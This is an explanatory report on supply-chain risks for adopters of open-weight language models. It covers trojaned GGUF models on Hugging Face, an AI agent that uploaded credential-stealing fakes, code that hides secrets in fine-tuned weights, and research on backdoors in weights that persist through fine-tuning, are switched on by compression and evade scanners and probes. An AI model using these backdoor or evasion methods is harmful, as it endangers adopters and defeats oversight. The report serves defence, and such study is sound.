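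All five models were still online on 27 November. Faisal reported the next day that Hugging Face had disabled them, by which time the download count had reached 2,807. On 29 November, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) confirmed through the hub's interface that all five were disabled. However, a copy of one timdedid model was still available that day on Ollama, another model-sharing site, where it had 173 downloads. Its fingerprint matched a malicious file in Düzgün's analysis. Disabling a repository also does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

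Düzgün's headline refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün notes in the article that downloads are not the same as people and that fewer users may have been affected. The number could also be higher if organisations shared a download internally. Nobody has established how many machines the trojan infected.

### Why a low count does not show that a hub is clean

The scan found five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories, or about one in 650,000. This rate may understate the risk, because the scan could detect only the kinds of attack it was designed to find, and only in models that were online that day.

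Pluto Security found fake Qwen2 models on the same hub with more than ten times as many downloads as the five models that Malspark found. The fake models relied on custom Python code rather than poisoned templates. Antipov reports that the hub's scanners missed what this code did because they searched for known malware and dangerous file formats. *Canary*, an undated audit of 185,000 GGUF models on the hub, looked for templates that change a model's behaviour without running any code. It reports 24 malicious models, nearly five times as many as Malspark found. Both counts could be correct, since the two audits may have used different definitions of "malicious" and examined the hub at different times.

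The date of a scan also affects what it finds. If Düzgün had run the scan on 25 November and looked only at templates, both Mir2k models would have passed. Reading templates and looking for appended data also would not reveal a backdoor trained into the weights.

### An AI agent that published malicious models

The fake Llama 3.2 fine-tune that JFrog traced to an AI agent appeared on 24 November and was gone before Malspark's scan two days later. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of JFrog's report, it combined several of the routes above. Its configuration pointed to malicious Python files, two pickle files contained the same code, and the chat template tried to break out of the template engine. Any of these could have run a program that collected passwords and access keys from the server.

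Fourteen seconds after uploading the malicious code, the agent ran it on the same machine, and the code published the agent's own access key and database password. JFrog used these to identify the agent as ARTEX, an offensive hacking tool running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but did not identify the person directing it.

Defenders can learn more from the agent's second fake, which contained only code and no pickle files, so scanners that look for dangerous pickles had nothing to detect. Both fakes sent stolen data to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face. A company firewall must allow traffic to the hub if staff download models there, so it might not have blocked the transfers.

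The case shows that an agent can build and test several malicious models within hours, too quickly for weekly or monthly scans to keep up. It has no known victims, so it provides little evidence of how much damage such agents do.

### Model code that steals secrets during fine-tuning

In April 2026 Li and colleagues showed that malicious model code can steal private data even when fine-tuning takes place on a machine with no network connection. The code uses the fine-tuned model itself to carry the data out.

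In one attack, the adopter downloads a model with custom code and fine-tunes it normally. During training, the code searches for text formatted like a secret, such as a password, an access key or an identity number. It then trains the model to memorise each secret and repeat it in response to a particular query. The code keeps this extra training out of the error figures the adopter sees. After the adopter puts the model online, the attacker sends the queries and reads the secrets in the replies. A check code in each reply shows whether the model has reproduced the secret correctly or generated a false one.

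Li and colleagues tested this on a Llama 3.2 model with three billion weights. They inserted artificial secrets into three public datasets, making up about 0.37% of the text. They counted an attempt as successful only if every character of the secret and its check code was correct.

| Task | Secrets recovered | Loss of performance on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 98.4% | 1.0% |
| Answering medical questions | 100% | 2.4% |
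| Summarising emails | 99.1% | 2.9% |

An earlier method that altered only the weights recovered none of these secrets. The new attack also recovered over 98% of the secrets from each of three larger models, though one of them lost 6% of its performance on code. On the medical data, the attack recovered 100% with full fine-tuning and 90.4% with an adapter trained on a compressed model. The recovery rate fell as the number of secrets grew. When secrets made up 0.68% of the text, the attack recovered 67% of them from the small model and 85% from an eight-billion-weight model.

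Four standard code scanners raised no alerts. Li and colleagues also had two AI models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, audit the code 30 times in total. Neither identified the attack in any audit, and both described the code as unusual engineering or data maintenance. Training took 13.8% longer than normal, but an adopter would notice this only by comparing it with a run without the attack.

Li and colleagues also tested differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit what a model can learn from any one example. It reduced recovery to zero but removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Malicious model code could also switch it off. Removing secrets from the data before training is safer because the code then has no secrets to memorise.

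The attack works only if the attacker knows roughly what the secrets look like and can query the finished model. The hospital's model is therefore a poor target if only nurses can use it and the software around it shows only one of three urgency labels. A public chatbot fine-tuned on the same letters would be a much better target. Li and colleagues acknowledge that someone who carefully traced how data moves through the code might find the attack, and they did not test closer monitoring of training.

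### A safe order of work

The hospital can avoid most of these attacks with six precautions, taken in order. None is enough alone.

The hospital should first choose a format that cannot carry code. If the provider publishes safetensors files, the hospital can download those and convert them to GGUF itself, so that the new file has no data hidden after the last tensor. If only a pickle file exists, the hospital should convert it on an isolated machine, because conversion usually requires opening the pickle, which can run hostile code. A safe format does not protect against the other files in the folder, and the conversion may copy the provider's chat template into the new file.

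Next, the hospital should leave "trust remote code" off and keep its loading libraries up to date. If the model won't load without custom code, the hospital should choose another model if possible. Otherwise, someone with the right skills has to read every Python file, because automatic scanners and AI auditors missed the attack that Li and colleagues built. Even with the setting off, an undiscovered flaw in the library could allow hostile code to run.

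The hospital should then record the exact version and fingerprint of every file, and load only those versions. Anyone who had pinned Mir2k's first version would not have received the armed template, but that version already contained the trojan. As KIberblick points out, an unchanged file may still be harmful. Each update needs the same checks as a new model.

The hospital should next read the chat template, which is short text that most adopters can read. It should check the template in the downloaded file, not the one on the hub's page. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, which described poisoned GGUF templates in 2025, warns that an attacker can make the page display a clean template while the download contains a different one. Conditions that depend on particular words in the user's message are suspicious, as are instructions unrelated to formatting. Splunk's *Trust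 at Inference Time* notes that templates can also contain system prompts, tool instructions and text to put at the start of a reply, so the hospital should read those too.

Replacing the supplied template with a reviewed one is safer still. It can also help the model refuse jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* reports that a hardened template with a safety-oriented system prompt raised these refusals by an average of 12.5% across seven models. But someone reading a template can miss a subtle instruction, and a clean template is not evidence that the model code or the weights are safe.

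The hospital should load the model only then, on an isolated machine with no network connection, passwords or patient data. A separate machine is better than a container, which shares the core of its operating system with the host. Antipov reports that one of the fake Qwen2 models had a script that could break out of its container and take over the server. If the machine must download from the hub, ThreatRoundup advises blocking it from writing there, which would have stopped the AI agent's fakes from sending out what they stole. Isolation can't expose code that runs only on a later date or after a particular input. It also doesn't stop the theft that Li and colleagues demonstrated, because the finished model carries the secrets out.

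Finally, the hospital can rebuild any GGUF file it did not make, copying only the weights and the metadata it has reviewed. Düzgün released a free tool, gguf-radar, that detects hidden data and poisoned templates and writes a clean file. KIberblick had not tested the tool and advised users to read its code before running it in isolation, because it had been public for only two days. The rebuilt file has a new fingerprint, which the hospital must record in place of the old one.

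A virus scan is worth running at each stage, but a clean result is weak evidence that a file is safe. Hugging Face's scan covers only files under 2 GB, according to KIberblick, and many language models are larger. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live Mir2k files. The attacker padded one trojan with filler, so that a scanner reading only the end of the file would miss it, and compressed the other to remove any recognisable signature. Rebuilding would have removed both trojans, but it copies the weights unchanged, along with any backdoor trained into them.

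## Hidden behaviours in the weights, and why fine-tuning may not remove them

The precautions for opening a model file do not remove a backdoor trained into the weights. Such a backdoor consists of values spread among the billions of numbers that also produce the model's ordinary answers, so it contains no code for a scanner to find.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described this risk for people who outsource training or fine-tune a pre-trained model. It showed that an attacker could build a network, such as a classifier of handwritten digits, that matched the best models on the user's own test samples but failed on inputs the attacker chose. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety training removes such backdoors from language models. According to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026),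 some backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

Two rates measure how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour, and the false triggering rate is the share of ordinary inputs that produce it. An attacker wants an attack success rate near 100% and a false triggering rate near zero.

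### How a backdoor gets into a model

Attackers usually plant hidden behaviours by poisoning the training data. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, did this to programming agents with 2,345 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair showed the same stage of a programming task. One contained the trigger, a comment in the code, and continued with a command that sent a file of passwords to the attacker. The other had no trigger and continued normally. Training on such pairs teaches a model to misbehave only when the trigger is present.

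An attacker who has a model's weights can edit them directly to add a backdoor. A method called BadEdit treats the backdoor as a fact to insert into the model, and uses about 15 example prompts to calculate the change needed in a few layers. Since this needs no training run, it would suit an attacker who re-publishes other people's models.

An attacker can also publish a tampered adapter and leave the source model alone. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained an adapter to flag prompt injections, which are inputs written to hijack an AI system. After 25 poisoned examples were added to the 546 clean ones, the adapter failed to flag any malicious test prompt that contained the trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7%, the same as without the poison. Ten poisoned examples had no effect, but the attack's average success rate rose from 31% with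 15 examples to 94% with 24. A larger model from the same family needed fewer examples, and five gave a 58% success rate.

Merging adapters creates a further risk, because an adopter may combine a useful adapter with a harmful one. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a review that also re-ran published attacks, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) merged a backdoored adapter with a clean one that changed different parts of the network. A four-billion-weight Qwen model refused 98–99% of harmful test requests before the merge and only 9–10% afterwards. Its accuracy on the clean adapter's task fell by about one point.

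### Why ordinary tests miss it

A test can reveal a backdoor only if it includes the trigger. Suppose the trigger in the hospital's model is a phrase that occurs in one referral letter in 100,000. The chance that at least one of the 2,000 test letters contains it is about 2%. Even if one did, a single wrong answer would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points, and nobody would investigate it.

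A trigger can be an ordinary feature of the input. Huang and colleagues used place names, languages, a formal writing style and a range of network addresses. Lelle's adapter had learned from a single reference to one technical document, but it also responded to references to others in the same series. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), Wen, Russinovich and colleagues used the length of the input, so an ordinary text could activate the backdoor once it was long enough. One of their models could try to email out the conversation after a long chat, even though nobody had typed anything suspicious.

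The attacker faces a trade-off, however. A rare trigger escapes testing but will seldom occur unless the attacker can insert it, for instance by having a letter sent to the hospital. A common trigger will occur without the attacker's help, but the hospital's tests are more likely to include it. If the model marked every letter over 300 words as routine, the 2,000 test letters would probably expose it. Wen and colleagues found small losses in ordinary accuracy, mostly under two points, but they measured it only on inputs that did not meet the length condition. Their results therefore do not show that such a backdoor would pass a test with many long texts.

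### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

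With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A set of 100 documents was not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If an attacker had needed to supply 0.1% of the text, as was previously assumed, that would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

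In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. Wen and colleagues needed only 90 poisoned examples to reach an average success rate of 91% with their length trigger.

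These results make it more plausible that an outsider could poison a provider's model by publishing web pages. They also mean that the hospital could not rely on the size of its own 20,000-letter archive for protection if somebody could add or relabel a few hundred letters.

But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complex one might need more examples. Souly and colleagues also did not show that a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the further training a provider normally does before release. In a related experiment, they found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The backdoor worked almost perfectly in every version at first, but its rate of decline depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data.

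### Does fine-tuning on clean data remove a backdoor?

Fine-tuning on clean data may not remove a backdoor, though many adopters would expect it to overwrite whatever was in the model before. Clean training left one weight of the two-feature classifier unchanged. In a deep network, it usually affects the backdoor, but it can weaken or strengthen it depending on how the two tasks interact.

Let L be the model's error on the backdoor task, so that a low L means a reliable backdoor. Let b be the gradient of this error, a list showing how fast the error would rise if each weight increased, and let c be the same list for the error on the adopter's clean data. A step of clean training changes the weights by −ηc, where η is the step size, and to a first approximation

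new L = old L − η (b · c)

where b · c means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Take a model with two weights, a step size of 0.1 and c = (1, 0). If b = (−2, −1), then b · c is −2, and the backdoor's error rises by 0.2, which weakens it. If b = (0, −1), the step has no effect. If b = (2, −1), the error falls by 0.2, and the adopter has strengthened the backdoor by training on clean data.

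An attacker can therefore make a backdoor last longer by aligning the two gradients before releasing the model. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) did this in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* with P-Trojan, a method that searches for a trigger whose gradient resembles that of an ordinary task. They planted backdoors in three small models using film-review data, fine-tuned the models on clean reviews, and then fine-tuned them again on programming and mathematics with some clean reviews mixed in. The table compares P-Trojan with a simple *BadNets*-style trigger made of rare words.

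| Model | Trigger | Success at release | After clean reviews | After new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | Simple | 100% | 70% | 10% |
| | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Simple | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Simple | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cui and colleagues report that P-Trojan's attack success rate was two to four times that of earlier methods. Its advantage over the simple trigger was much larger, because clean fine-tuning had nearly removed that backdoor. BadEdit's backdoors also persisted, but they had worked only about half the time before fine-tuning.

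The clean reviews in the last stage helped preserve P-Trojan's backdoor. When Cui and colleagues left them out for the 1.5-billion-weight model, the attack's success rate fell to 67%. Adopters often mix in old data like this to stop a model forgetting earlier skills. The same model was also worse at mathematics after all the training, solving 41% of the problems compared with 59% for a model that had never had a backdoor. An adopter would have needed a clean model for comparison to notice the difference.

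Zhan and colleagues tested larger models and a more realistic sequence of training. They gave each backdoored programming agent 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning and then 150 steps of reinforcement learning, all on clean tasks. They also made a hardened version of each backdoor by strengthening it and aligning it with ordinary training before release.

| Model | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
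|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion weights | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

All the ordinary backdoors had started at 100%, so fine-tuning had removed most of their effect. Reinforcement learning then removed almost none of the rest. In a second test, with the trigger at the earliest possible point, the ordinary backdoor in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. With 100 test inputs, this rise could be chance.

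A success rate of 7% is still dangerous if the attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 52%. An agent that reads hundreds of files a day could easily encounter the trigger ten times.

Good performance on a new task is not evidence that fine-tuning has removed a backdoor. Wen and colleagues planted a length-triggered backdoor that made a model reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. After they fine-tuned the model on the unrelated task of sorting news articles by topic, the backdoor's success rate fell to about 40%. The model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a model without the backdoor, a difference too small for any adopter to investigate.

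### Training aimed at removing backdoors

Some developers give a suspect model extra safety training. Li and colleagues tried this on five models, each with a backdoor that switched off refusals, using 50 examples of refusing harmful requests. In one Qwen model, the backdoor's success rate fell from 56% to 6%. In the other four, it rose by two to eight points. That is only one to four of the 50 test prompts, so it is fairer to say that the training did nothing to those backdoors. The training also made one of the four, a Llama base model, comply with every harmful request even without the trigger.

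Huang and colleagues had more success with an indirect method. The defender plants a second, known backdoor in the model and then trains the model to ignore it, hoping that the unknown one disappears too. In 115 experiments on an eight-billion-weight Qwen model, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals. Some of the rest survived in full or in part, while for others the original trigger now set off the defender's planted behaviour.

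Training the model to ignore the known backdoor then removed nearly all the original backdoors that remained. In one version of this training, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. But the researchers could still find signs inside the network that the model detected the old trigger. Planting another backdoor in a model that already had two to four erased only about 36% of them.

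This is promising for defenders, who would not need to know the original trigger. However, Huang and colleagues tested only one model and did not harden the original backdoors against later training the way Cui and Zhan did. The hospital would also have to plant a backdoor in its own model, and it could not confirm that the unknown backdoor had existed or been removed.

### Behaviour that fine-tuning switches on

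Fine-tuning is an obstacle for the attacker in the attacks so far, but it triggers the attack in *Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2026). The model behaves normally when the adopter downloads and tests it, and the unwanted behaviour appears only after the adopter fine-tunes it on harmless data.

To build such a model, the attacker simulates the adopter's fine-tuning. At each step, the attacker briefly fine-tunes a copy of the model on general-purpose data, measures how far the copy is from the planted behaviour, and adjusts the original model so that the next copy will come closer. A separate penalty keeps the original close to a clean model, so that the planted behaviour doesn't show before fine-tuning. Adding random noise to the weights during the attack helps it work when the adopter's fine-tuning differs from the simulation.

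One planted behaviour made the model advertise a fast-food brand in its answers. The table gives the share of answers that named the brand after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on four datasets.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Mathematics | Programming | Medical questions | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.3% | 65.3% | 47.2% | 43.8% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 0.3% | 27.5% | 11.3% | 48.3% | 0.1% |

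Clean versions of both models almost never named the brand after the same training. The general instruction data probably suppressed the advertising because it includes many ordinary answers to everyday questions, which directly contradict the advertising. The mathematics data had no such answers. The brand appeared in replies to general questions, so an adopter who tested the fine-tuned model only on mathematics could easily miss it.

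The attack's success depended heavily on the adopter's choices in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, although they describe it as robust to them. In the Llama model, switching from full fine-tuning to a LoRA adapter cut the advertising rate from 43.6% to 8.8% on medical questions and from 26.1% to 3.6% on mathematics. Doubling the learning rate cut both to below 1%. The hospital, which uses LoRA, would have been a harder target than the headline results suggest, although an attacker who expected LoRA might be able to rehearse with it.

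The attack also damaged the models. Phi-2's score on a test of school science fell from 76.3% to 66.5%, and its mathematics score from 56.7% to 51.3%. An adopter might attribute such losses to the quirks of a small model, or might choose a better model. Gloaguen and colleagues tested no model larger than three billion weights because the rehearsals need so much computing.

The adopter can repeat safety tests after fine-tuning, since a clean result on the source model does not show that the fine-tuned model is safe. The planted behaviour appeared within a few hundred steps, so a short trial run would have revealed it to someone who asked the model general questions.

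### Behaviour that compression switches on

Gloaguen and colleagues also cite earlier attacks in which quantization is the trigger, including one on the GGUF format. These attacks work because quantization rounds the weights. If the compressed format allows only steps of 0.1, then 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many full-precision models therefore round to the same compressed one, and an attacker can look for one that behaves well before rounding and badly after.

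The hospital would therefore not be safe even if it compressed the original itself, because whoever made the original could have designed it to change when compressed. The hospital should test the compressed, fine-tuned model it will use, rather than rely on tests of any earlier version.

### How far the results apply to real models

Some attacks work much less well on newer models than their inventors reported. BadEdit worked almost perfectly on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. When Li and colleagues tried it on three recent models and two tasks, it succeeded 40%, 21% and 11% of the time in three of the six combinations of model and task, and almost never in the others. The 40% came from a model that classified only 32% of news articles correctly, too few to be useful. Cui and colleagues reported higher success rates for BadEdit on similar models, at 49–69%, but they measured success differently.

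Li and colleagues also failed to reproduce a backdoor that spreads between languages. Its inventors had poisoned training data in one or two languages and reported success rates above 90% in others. Li and colleagues found a success rate of zero in all 24 tests on models with one to four billion weights. This offers little reassurance to adopters of large models, because the original work found that the backdoor spread more easily as models grew.

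Other attacks were easy to detect. When half of the training examples for an agent were poisoned, the larger models in the review carried out the malicious action on 70–100% of ordinary inputs, which any test would reveal. Zhan and colleagues' largest agent solved 33.7% of a set of programming tasks before they planted the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards. An adopter who compared the backdoored agent's score with the provider's published score would have rejected the agent.

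However, the review found that backdoors in merged adapters did not weaken. Backdoors in the part of a model that turns words into numbers succeeded every time on all three recent models, and the models' accuracy on ordinary inputs was at least 90%. Newer models are therefore not safer in general, and an adopter can't infer much about one kind of attack from the failure of another.

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than ten billion weights, and the largest had 30 billion. Many open-weight models are far bigger. Souly and colleagues note that the evidence on whether backdoors persist in bigger models is inconclusive, although *Sleeper Agents* found that they were more likely to persist in larger models.

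None of these studies reports a backdoor that a real attacker had trained into the weights of a widely used model; the researchers planted all the backdoors they tested. The malicious models that Düzgün and others found on Hugging Face in 2026 used code, chat templates and hidden programs. These attacks are probably easier to make and more reliable than backdoors in the weights, so the hospital should deal with them first. But the lack of a reported case is only limited reassurance about the weights, because neither a file scan nor an ordinary accuracy test would have found such a backdoor.

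## Testing a model for hidden behaviours

An adopter who has a model's files can search for a backdoor more systematically than by trying random inputs. Some tests make the model repeat text it memorised in training, while others examine the numbers inside it or compare it with a trusted version. Many of these tests do not require knowing the trigger, but they all rely on assumptions about how the attacker planted the backdoor.

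### How Microsoft's scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that exploits the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned training examples, which contain the trigger. The scanner only needs to run the model, not retrain it.

The scanner first draws out memorised text. It gives the model the part of the chat template that comes before a user's message, but no message. The model then generates a message and a reply, often from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how freely the model chooses each next word, because a single setting might keep producing the same text. In the researchers' own poisoned models, the trigger appeared in 42–95% of the outputs on average, depending on the model and the planted behaviour.

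The scanner next looks for recurring fragments. It groups similar outputs, keeps short strings of characters that occur in at least a third of the outputs in a group, and joins those that overlap. It passes only the fragments from the largest group to the next step.

It then cuts these fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens (words or parts of words) and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. Leaving out some corrections for degenerate outputs, each candidate's score is

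score = γA + δH − ζD

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weightings and a low score is suspicious. A is the attention that the prompt's words pay to the candidate, meaning how much the candidate influences the way the model processes them. It is low for a real trigger, which the model handles almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H is the entropy of the output, a measure of how undecided the model is about the next word. D measures how unlikely the model's usual answer has become.

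Suppose a model normally gives ten possible next words a probability of 10% each, so the entropy is 2.3. If a trigger makes one of them 99% likely, the entropy falls to about 0.08. Each of the other nine words falls to about 0.1%, so if the usual answer began with one of those, D for that word rises from 2.3 to 6.8. The fall in entropy and the rise in D both lower the score.

Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates works. For backdoors that produce a fixed reply, it puts each candidate in front of 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of Japan and the boiling point of water. It flags the model if the similarity between the answers rises by over 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

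The scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly, because many backdoors also respond to approximate versions. When Bullwinkel and colleagues removed tokens from the trigger at random, a single remaining token activated the backdoor about half the time in the smallest model. Llama models often responded to three or more tokens, while the backdoor in Phi-4-mini was harder to activate. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that alternative trigger words could produce harmful answers. However, an attacker could train a model to ignore approximate triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test the scanner against such a model.

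### How often the scanner succeeds

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 5 of 6 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
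| | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 |
| | All fixed-reply models | 36 of 41 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

The scanner missed five fixed-reply models. In two of them, the trigger was not among the fragments the scanner kept. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the planted reply above the trigger.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a false-alarm rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none on 13 clean models. Supporting a rate below 1% would take about 300 clean models without a false alarm. The 13 models also went through only the fixed-reply test, so the false-alarm rate for insecure code is unknown.

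The scanner's main assumption is that the model learned a fixed trigger through supervised fine-tuning on poisoned examples. In the experiments, half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which probably made them easy to memorise. An attacker who hides 250 documents in a provider's pre-training data might leave much less memorised text to extract. Triggers that depend on meaning are also a problem. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) planted a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. When they tried to extract memorised text, only 1 of 512 outputs was related to it.

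The scanner searches for triggers without knowing the planted behaviour, but its last step needs a score suited to that behaviour. Suppose the hospital's model labels 80% of letters routine, 15% urgent and 5% emergency. Two letters chosen at random would get the same label about 67% of the time. A trigger that made the model label every letter routine would raise this by only 33 percentage points, below the scanner's threshold of 50. The hospital would have to write its own final test, using letters instead of general questions.

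Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence. It warns that the scanner needs the model's files and may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as triggers inserted to identify a model.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe monitors a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing an input. To build a simple probe, a researcher averages the activations for each of two contrasting sets of texts and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction u. The probe scores a new input with activations h by calculating h · u.

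*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues used such a probe in 2024 on models from *Sleeper Agents*. They built it from texts that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that the probes had an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen input that activated the backdoor would score higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. But the same paper cites evidence that this kind of signal appears specifically in models with an internal conflict, so other backdoored models might not show it.

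A probe of this kind detects a backdoor only when an input activates it. The hospital could run one alongside its model and send any letters it flags to a nurse, but the probe could not rule out a backdoor before the model was used unless the test letters contained the trigger.

Results also depend on how the attacker trained the backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports probe tests on 40 language models. The average AUROC was 0.998 when the planted response immediately followed the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. Both figures are optimistic for an adopter, because the researchers built the probes from examples containing the real triggers and counted only each model's best layer.

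Some researchers hope to find a signal common to many backdoors. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) identified five internal features that recurred across different backdoors in a Qwen3 model. Suppressing one of them reduced the success of a backdoor in an adapter by 96%. But when the researchers wrote a similar backdoor directly into the weights, suppressing any one of the five reduced its success by at most 42%.

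Haselhorst and colleagues look for unusual inputs instead. They train a trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then search a larger collection for prompts where the two models' activations still differ. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger often stand out too, so the defender can learn roughly what the trigger is about. The method suits triggers such as the Harry Potter one, but a person must still investigate the flagged prompts to reach a verdict, and the collection must include something close to the trigger.

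### Testing adapters and comparing with a trusted copy

An adapter is small enough to examine separately. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, summarised each adapter in 20 statistics, such as how strongly its changes were concentrated in one direction. For each of three model families, they trained a classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. Each classifier correctly sorted all 50 clean and 50 poisoned test adapters. But the poisoned test adapters had the same two types of trigger as those used in training, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the classifiers would detect new attacks. An adopter would also need hundreds of labelled adapters for its own source model.

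Lelle found that simple measures of the size of an adapter's changes also separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly. Testers can instead run the adapter on test inputs, but this works only if some of those inputs resemble the unknown trigger.

An adopter with a trusted copy of the source model can look for changes that the supplier had no reason to make. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) condensed the differences between a small Gemma model and its fine-tuned versions into a one-page table of the words most affected. Bulut then gave a commercial language model the table and a description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do. The backdoor in the study redirected web requests in generated code to a different address.

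| What the reviewing model read | Backdoored full fine-tunes flagged | Backdoored adapters flagged | Clean full fine-tunes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in weights | 40 of 47 | 0 of 48 | 7 of 320 |
| Differences in outputs on six example tasks | 46 of 47 | 41 of 48 | 1 of 160 |

The output comparison required only 12 short runs of the models. It worked without the trigger because the backdoor had slightly changed word probabilities even on ordinary tasks. Bulut had designed the weight table around this kind of backdoor. The weight table was much worse at finding others, and missed all 12 that changed one character of an address.

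Bulut also cites concurrent work in which two leading AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, could inspect the suspect model's weights and run it. Astra flagged 73% and Opus 56% of 114 models in which researchers had planted a backdoor by editing a few neurons. Astra flagged only one of 103 unedited models, but it gave no verdict on the other 102.

An attacker who anticipates these comparisons can evade them. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested several methods on the same backdoors. The best weight comparison placed a word describing the planted behaviour among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Comparisons of outputs and activations often failed when the researchers had trained the backdoored model to behave like the original on ordinary text. Rearranging the model's internal units hid the backdoor from the weight comparisons. No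 method withstood both forms of evasion, so an adopter should compare both the model's weights and its outputs with the original's.

Some apparent detections were also misleading. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on prompts that contained the trigger but were paired with normal answers, and one method ranked the trigger just as highly in those models. The method had detected text the model learned to recognise, which was not necessarily a sign of a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports finding part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, but an adopter would still have to check that a recovered word changes the model's behaviour.

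Comparing a model with a trusted copy also cannot find a backdoor that was already in the trusted copy. The hospital could use a comparison to check what the volunteer had done to the provider's model, but not to check whether the provider's original contained a backdoor.

### What the TrojAI programme found

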